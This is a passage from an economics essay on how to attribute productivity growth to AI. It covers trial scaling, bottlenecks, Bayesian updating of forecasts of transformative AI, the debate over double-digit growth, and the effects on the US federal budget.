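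The newer scenarios from Korinek and colleagues assume smaller savings but differ widely in how much work AI does. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. GDP is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent larger, respectively, than it would be without AI. These figures exceed the TFP gains in the table, probably in part because higher productivity attracts more investment.

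### Testing the scaling step by step

#### Assigned and voluntary use

In many trials, researchers or managers give people a tool that suits the task and show them how to use it. Outside trials, people often have to work out for themselves whether AI can help, and aleximas cites a survey in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained. Researchers have also focused on jobs that suit AI, such as programming and customer service. Applying trial results to all work exposed to AI therefore tends to overstate the national total.

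A five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya came closer to ordinary use, because the owners could ask an AI assistant for advice on whatever they liked. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while weaker ones did 8 to 10 percent worse.

Trials can also understate the national total because workers outside them choose when to use AI. People who know their work use AI where it helps most, and METR's second trial missed many such tasks because developers withheld them from the study. Relying on trials of old tools also lowers the estimate if newer tools save more time.

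#### Bottlenecks

Soto and colleagues point out that making one task 10 percent more efficient need not raise a firm's output proportionally, because other steps may hold it back. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the bottleneck was checking code. Reviewers each had to handle about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment, while automated checks took over much of the work. If the company had required people to read everything as carefully as before, finished code could have piled up.

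The cost of a bottleneck depends on how easily people can replace slow work with fast work. Cunningham (2025) gives a formula for this:

output with AI ÷ output without AI = (1 − s + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Here s is the share of working time that the affected tasks took before AI, and β is how many times faster AI makes them. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily people switch towards the tasks that have become cheaper. The table applies the formula to Anthropic's inputs, s = 0.11 and β = 5.

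| ε | Meaning | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work always needs the tasks in fixed proportions | 10% |
| 0.5 | People can switch a little | 13% |
| 1 | Each task keeps the same share of working time | 19% |
| 2 | People switch easily to the faster tasks | 44% |

Anthropic's calculation, which gives a gain of 19 percent (0.177 as a logarithm), assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If tasks come in fixed proportions, the gain is about half as large. Even infinitely fast AI would then add only 12 percent, because the other 89 percent of the work would take as long as before. Estimates like Anthropic's are too high if slow tasks hold back the rest, and too low if work can shift easily toward the tasks AI speeds up. The elasticity matters less for Acemoglu's forecast because his savings per task are smaller.

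#### Sales taken from rivals

A firm can gain from AI at another firm's expense. In field experiments that aleximas reviews, AI chatbots for customer service raised sales by 16 percent. If a shop's sales rise from $100 to $116 and $12 of the increase comes from customers who would have bought the same things elsewhere, total sales rise by only $4. A national estimate scaled up from the shop's results would be four times the true gain.

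A trial inside one company cannot detect losses at its competitors, which is a version of the missing-intercept problem. The same problem affects the 4 percent productivity gain among European firms that use AI. It may also affect the gains in Baslandze and colleagues' survey, which were most closely linked to developing products and reaching customers. Because the survey measures productivity by revenue, some of those gains could also come from higher profit margins.

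Hulten's formula avoids this error in principle, because it counts the resources AI saves, not the sales firms gain by using it. Economists reintroduce the error if they use firms' revenue gains to estimate those savings.

#### New products and faster research

Hulten's formula measures the gain from doing existing work more cheaply, so it misses new products and some improvements in quality. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also in aleximas's review, AI reduced the number of breast scan readings by radiologists by 44 percent, and screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers. A cost calculation would include the radiologists' time saved but not the additional cancers detected.

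AI can also add variety. Reimers and Waldfogel, in a study that aleximas summarises, found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers had more good books, and they estimate that consumer surplus could eventually rise by 25 to 50 percent. Because the formula omits such effects, it understates AI's benefits, though GDP would also exclude much of what patients and readers gain.

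Faster research could be the largest omission, because it could raise growth every year instead of once. If research adds 1 percent a year to national TFP and AI makes researchers 20 percent more productive, growth would rise by 0.2 percentage points a year, about three times Acemoglu's estimate of the effect on existing tasks.

There is some evidence that AI speeds up research at AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the inference assumes that a line of code written by AI is as useful as a line written before AI took over the work. Even if Kwa is right, faster research at one AI company would raise national productivity only after other firms had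 used the resulting models.

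## How wrong attribution distorts forecasts of transformative AI

People who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, often look for its first signs in recent growth. If they credit AI with growth it did not cause, they will probably expect too much too soon. They may also miss a change that is still building if they take a weak effect so far as a sign that AI will stay unimportant.

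### Premature credit and premature dismissal

Crediting AI too early means mistaking a temporary gain for a technological trend. Suppose firms spend three years releasing workers they had hoarded, which raises productivity growth by 0.7 points a year. Productivity ends up about 2 percent higher, and growth then returns to its old rate. A forecaster who attributed the extra growth to AI and projected it over ten years would expect a gain of 7 percent.

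An investment boom can lead to the same mistake, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. For AI investment to add half a percentage point to GDP growth every year for a decade, its share of GDP would have to rise by roughly 5 percentage points. That share cannot keep rising indefinitely, however useful AI turns out to be.

The opposite error is to dismiss transformative AI too early. In Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov says that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), that TFP has since been falling, and that there has been no AI miracle. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, records TFP growth in both years. Even if Mihov is right about the data, they are weak evidence of how AI will affect the economy in the 2030s.

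Some modest forecasts also imply that hardly any effect should be visible yet. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP, but that its contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at only 0.2 percentage points, in 2032. Ordinary-looking figures for 2026 are consistent with this forecast, so they are not a reason to reject it or to dismiss AI.

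Steady growth can also hide a large effect from AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites evidence that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, although major technologies arrived at intervals. One possible reason is that each new technology makes up for older ones as their effects fade. AI could do the same without changing the published growth rate.

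The first error can lead to the second. If a forecaster credits AI with a rebound from the pandemic, the end of that rebound will look like a failure of AI, even if AI's real contribution is rising.

### How much one year of growth should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data if transformative AI comes early ÷ chance of the data if it comes late)

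Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035 ("early") and an 80 percent chance of arriving later or never ("late"). The odds of early arrival are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. Without AI, productivity would grow by an average of 1.5 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about as much as it varied from 1992 to 2025. Any year with growth below 3 percent counts as ordinary.

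In this example, the late view is that AI has had no effect so far, which makes the chance of an ordinary year 84 percent. The early view is that AI already adds 0.2 points to growth, which makes average growth 1.7 percent and the chance of an ordinary year 81 percent. After an ordinary year, the odds of the early view fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 = 0.24, so the forecaster should lower its probability by one percentage point, from 20 to 19 percent.

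The table shows how the answer changes if the early view predicts a larger effect by now. These likelihoods are illustrative.

| Effect on growth so far, according to the early view | Chance of an ordinary year on that view | Probability of early AI after an ordinary year | Probability after a year above 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 81% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 point | 63% | 16% | 37% |
| 2 points | 37% | 10% | 50% |

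In the first row, a boom year should not change the forecaster's probability much either. Using the exact growth rate does not help. The actual 2.1 percent for 2025 is slightly closer to 1.7 than to 1.5, so it would raise the probability from 20 to 21 percent. Even five ordinary years in a row would lower it only to 17 percent if the predicted effect stayed at 0.2 points.

But believers in early transformative AI expect the effect to grow. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios appears after 2027. They note that the muted labour-market effects so far fit both the modest scenario and the start of the extreme one. An ordinary year for the economy in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against the extreme scenario. That scenario has GDP growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, so ordinary growth that year would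 practically rule it out.

The calculation is fair only if forecasters state their predictions in advance. Someone who said in 2023 that AI would add two points to growth by 2026 belongs in the bottom row and should have become much less confident. Lowering the prediction to 0.2 points after seeing the data would let them stay confident without accounting for the evidence against their original forecast.

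### Old tools and early indicators

Much of the evidence published in 2026 describes tools from 2023 to 2025. CSIS's industry data and the Danish pay records end in 2024, and Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey of executives in January 2026. By the time researchers have analysed such data, firms have moved on to newer models.

The gap is large because AI has improved quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If that pace holds, a model two years newer needs a ninth of the computing power for the same performance. They also cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. Productivity studies from 2024 could not have measured the effects of tools like these.

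This vintage problem makes old studies a poor guide to current tools, but it is not evidence that current tools have large effects. If people dismiss every disappointing study because it tested last year's model, no study can count as evidence against large effects. Repeating the same study with each generation of tools would be more informative. METR came close to this with its two trials of software developers, but so many developers refused to work without AI in the second trial that the results are hard to compare.

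Forecasters can also use indicators that move before productivity does.

| Indicator | When it should move | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as the length of software task a model can finish | First | Firms may not use what models can do |
| Cost of completing a given task | First | The task may be a small part of the work |
| Intensity of use, such as the share of work hours spent with AI | Next | People may use AI on work of little value |
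| Revenue of AI companies | Next | Customers may gain less than they pay, or far more |
| Productivity of firms and industries that use AI | Later | Adopters may differ from other firms |
| National productivity | Last | Many other causes affect it |

Carollo and colleagues report that leading indicators such as AI use and revenue were growing rapidly in 2026, and companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But they find little effect on national productivity, a lagging indicator.

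Revenue can miss an important part of AI adoption, the use of open models, because these models are cheap or free. In March 2026, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open models. But the models' share was growing substantially on OpenRouter and Vercel, which route requests to different AI models. Customers of these services use AI heavily, so Carollo and colleagues think this growth could be an early sign of wider adoption.

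Intensity of use is probably the most helpful indicator for forecasting productivity growth, since a capable model does little for a firm that hardly uses it. None of the indicators has a long enough record to show how many years of warning it gives.

### The dispute over double-digit growth

Forecasts for the next decade differ widely. Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push economic growth to around 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* says it could reach 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles during the 2030s and then doubles again. Elon Musk has endorsed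 this view.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) replied to these forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous.

An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in that time and a hundred times as large in 30 years. Since growth would rise gradually, it would have to be faster in later years to make up for the slow early ones. If growth stays at 2 percent for five years, the economy has to grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double within the original 15 years.

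#### How automation could cause explosive growth

Moll and Imas do not think that economic theory rules out double-digit growth. In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful because there are not enough workers to run them. If capital's share of income is 40 percent, doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32). If machines can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output, and a simple version of the textbook model gives

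growth = share of output invested × annual output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

If people invest 30 percent of output, each dollar of capital produces $0.80 a year and 10 percent of capital wears out annually, the economy grows by 0.30 × 0.80 − 0.10 = 14 percent a year. If each dollar of capital produces only $0.40, the economy grows by 2 percent. The prediction of explosive growth therefore depends heavily on how much each dollar of capital would produce in a fully automated economy, which no one can yet observe.

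Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its model could exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, but that growth above 30 percent would require automating 50 to 70 percent of them. Anthropic's extreme scenario has lower growth, at 15 percent in 2030, when AI does nearly a third of the economy's tasks. Its modest scenario raises GDP growth by less than half a percentage point by 2030.

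#### What could hold growth back

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of five assumptions to hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

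The second assumption, that automated goods keep their share of spending, is easy to overlook. Suppose these goods make up 30 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year. They add 0.30 × 30 = 9 points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that they shrink to 5 percent of spending, the same output growth adds only 1.5 points. People would then spend most of their money on things AI cannot easily supply more of, such as land or personal care, and slow growth in those would hold back GDP growth.

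A list of five conditions can make double-digit growth look less likely than it is. If each condition had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But the conditions are not independent, since AI that can automate research would probably also automate other work faster. Growth could also be slower but still very high if some conditions held only in part.

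The two sides mostly agree about what AI can do. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work faster than almost anywhere else. The Harvard economist Furman also expects less than the industry does. He told Yicai that productivity growth would probably rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent, not to 10. He thinks around a tenth of firms have learned how to get large gains from AI, while most have hardly used it and some have become less productive while they experiment. He is fairly optimistic because the other firms could still catch up, even if models stopped improving.

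#### Automated research

The best reason to think that AI could break the historical pattern is that it might automate research. Past technologies helped researchers, but people still had to do most of the work, and ideas tended to become harder to find. Suppose that each time technology doubles, new ideas become three times as hard to find. If research effort only doubles over the same period, technology then improves at two thirds of its earlier rate. If better AI raises research effort fourfold, technology improves at four thirds of its earlier rate, and the next doubling comes sooner.

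Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop a model in which progress in one field also makes research in others more productive. They find that automating research makes explosive growth more likely, and that the effects of automation could be slow at first but compound rapidly. In the early years, it would be hard to distinguish from a disappointing technology.

Korinek, also an author of that paper, reaches a very different result in Anthropic's scenarios, where faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme case, because physical tasks such as experiments still limit the pace of research. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, but neither result comes from productivity data.

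*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that bottlenecks, the steps AI cannot speed up, can keep growth from exploding even when AI automates the production of ideas. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* accepts that fully automating research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but expects most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work.

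What national productivity statistics imply about forecasts of transformative AI depends on where the gains appear first. If they come from automating ordinary work, productivity should rise early in many industries, and weak figures are a reason to doubt the forecasts. If they come first from research, AI companies could speed up greatly before national productivity rises. Weak figures would then be less informative, and forecasters would need to watch the pace of research directly.

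### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has made a public bet on productivity with Robert Gordon, who doubted the computer boom. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon had pointed out that it grew by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, though later revisions have raised that figure. Brynjolfsson expected AI to bring a large improvement, possibly after an initial dip.

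Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026. It needs to grow by only about 1.2 percent a year over the remaining three and a half years to average 1.8 percent for the decade, so he would win even if growth fell back to 1.5 percent and AI added nothing more.

His lead also does not depend on AI's contribution so far. Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point of the roughly 14 percent growth in productivity since 2019. Without that half point, productivity would still have grown by about 2.0 percent a year.

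People who expect Brynjolfsson to win also disagree about why. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of his co-founders at Workhelix, quotes another co-founder, Daniel Rock, who credits the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is still too new to show up in the national data. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Gordon conceded early on that the pandemic would probably help productivity a little by speeding up digitisation. If that effect proves larger than Gordon thought, Brynjolfsson could win because of it.

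The bet fairly tests a forecast of productivity growth, but not the cause of that growth. To test the cause as well, the bettors could have added a second condition, such as productivity growth accelerating more in industries that use AI heavily than in others, excluding companies that sell AI. Meeting that condition would still not prove that AI caused the growth, but a general recovery would be less likely to meet it.

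Moll's bet has a similar weakness. He wins if American GDP per person grows by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. He would still win if growth peaked at 12 percent, even though that would disprove his and Imas's claim about double-digit growth.

### What misattribution could cost the federal budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that Congress uses to set taxes and spending. In its February 2026 outlook, it expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, partly offsetting slow growth in the supply of workers (CBO 2026). Dynan and colleagues, citing CBO's full report, say this adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade. According to BMO, this leaves output 1 percent higher by 2036.

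CSIS warns that if the recent rise in productivity growth proves temporary, the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over ten years than projected. By a rule of thumb that CSIS takes from CBO, 0.1 points of productivity growth changes the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion, so CBO's adjustment for AI is worth only about that much. The $2.2 trillion corresponds to a much larger shortfall, about 0.7 points a year, or about two thirds of the 1.1-point acceleration that CSIS measures since 2013–2019. CSIS gets this figure by assuming that all of the acceleration due to slower growth in hours disappears. If half does, the cost is $1.1 trillion.

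CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) projects a total deficit of $24.4 trillion for 2027–2036. An error in the AI adjustment alone would add a little over 1 percent to that, and CSIS's worst case would add about 9 percent. The worst case assumes that CBO's forecast includes all of the gains from slower growth in hours. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects faster productivity growth than in the past decade, but it has GDP growing by an average of only 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The Trump administration expects 3.0 percent, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*, so a disappointment would hurt its plans more.

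CBO could also be too cautious. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost from AI, though he does not think anyone can know. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth a year would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after 30 years, offsetting about half the rise CBO projects. A government that ignored this possibility might cut spending or raise taxes more than it needed to.

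Even then, faster growth would not fix the budget by itself. About 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending falling relative to GDP. Retirees' Social Security benefits, for instance, rise with prices rather than wages. Congress has usually let much of its other spending keep pace with the economy, so it might not accept such a decline.

Interest rates pose a more immediate problem. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has argued that higher productivity growth lets the economy expand without causing inflation, which would leave room for lower rates. If the Fed cut rates because of a gain that turned out to be temporary, demand could exceed supply and push up prices. Even a lasting gain would not necessarily justify lower rates. CBO expects faster productivity growth to help keep interest rates above their average of the past decade.
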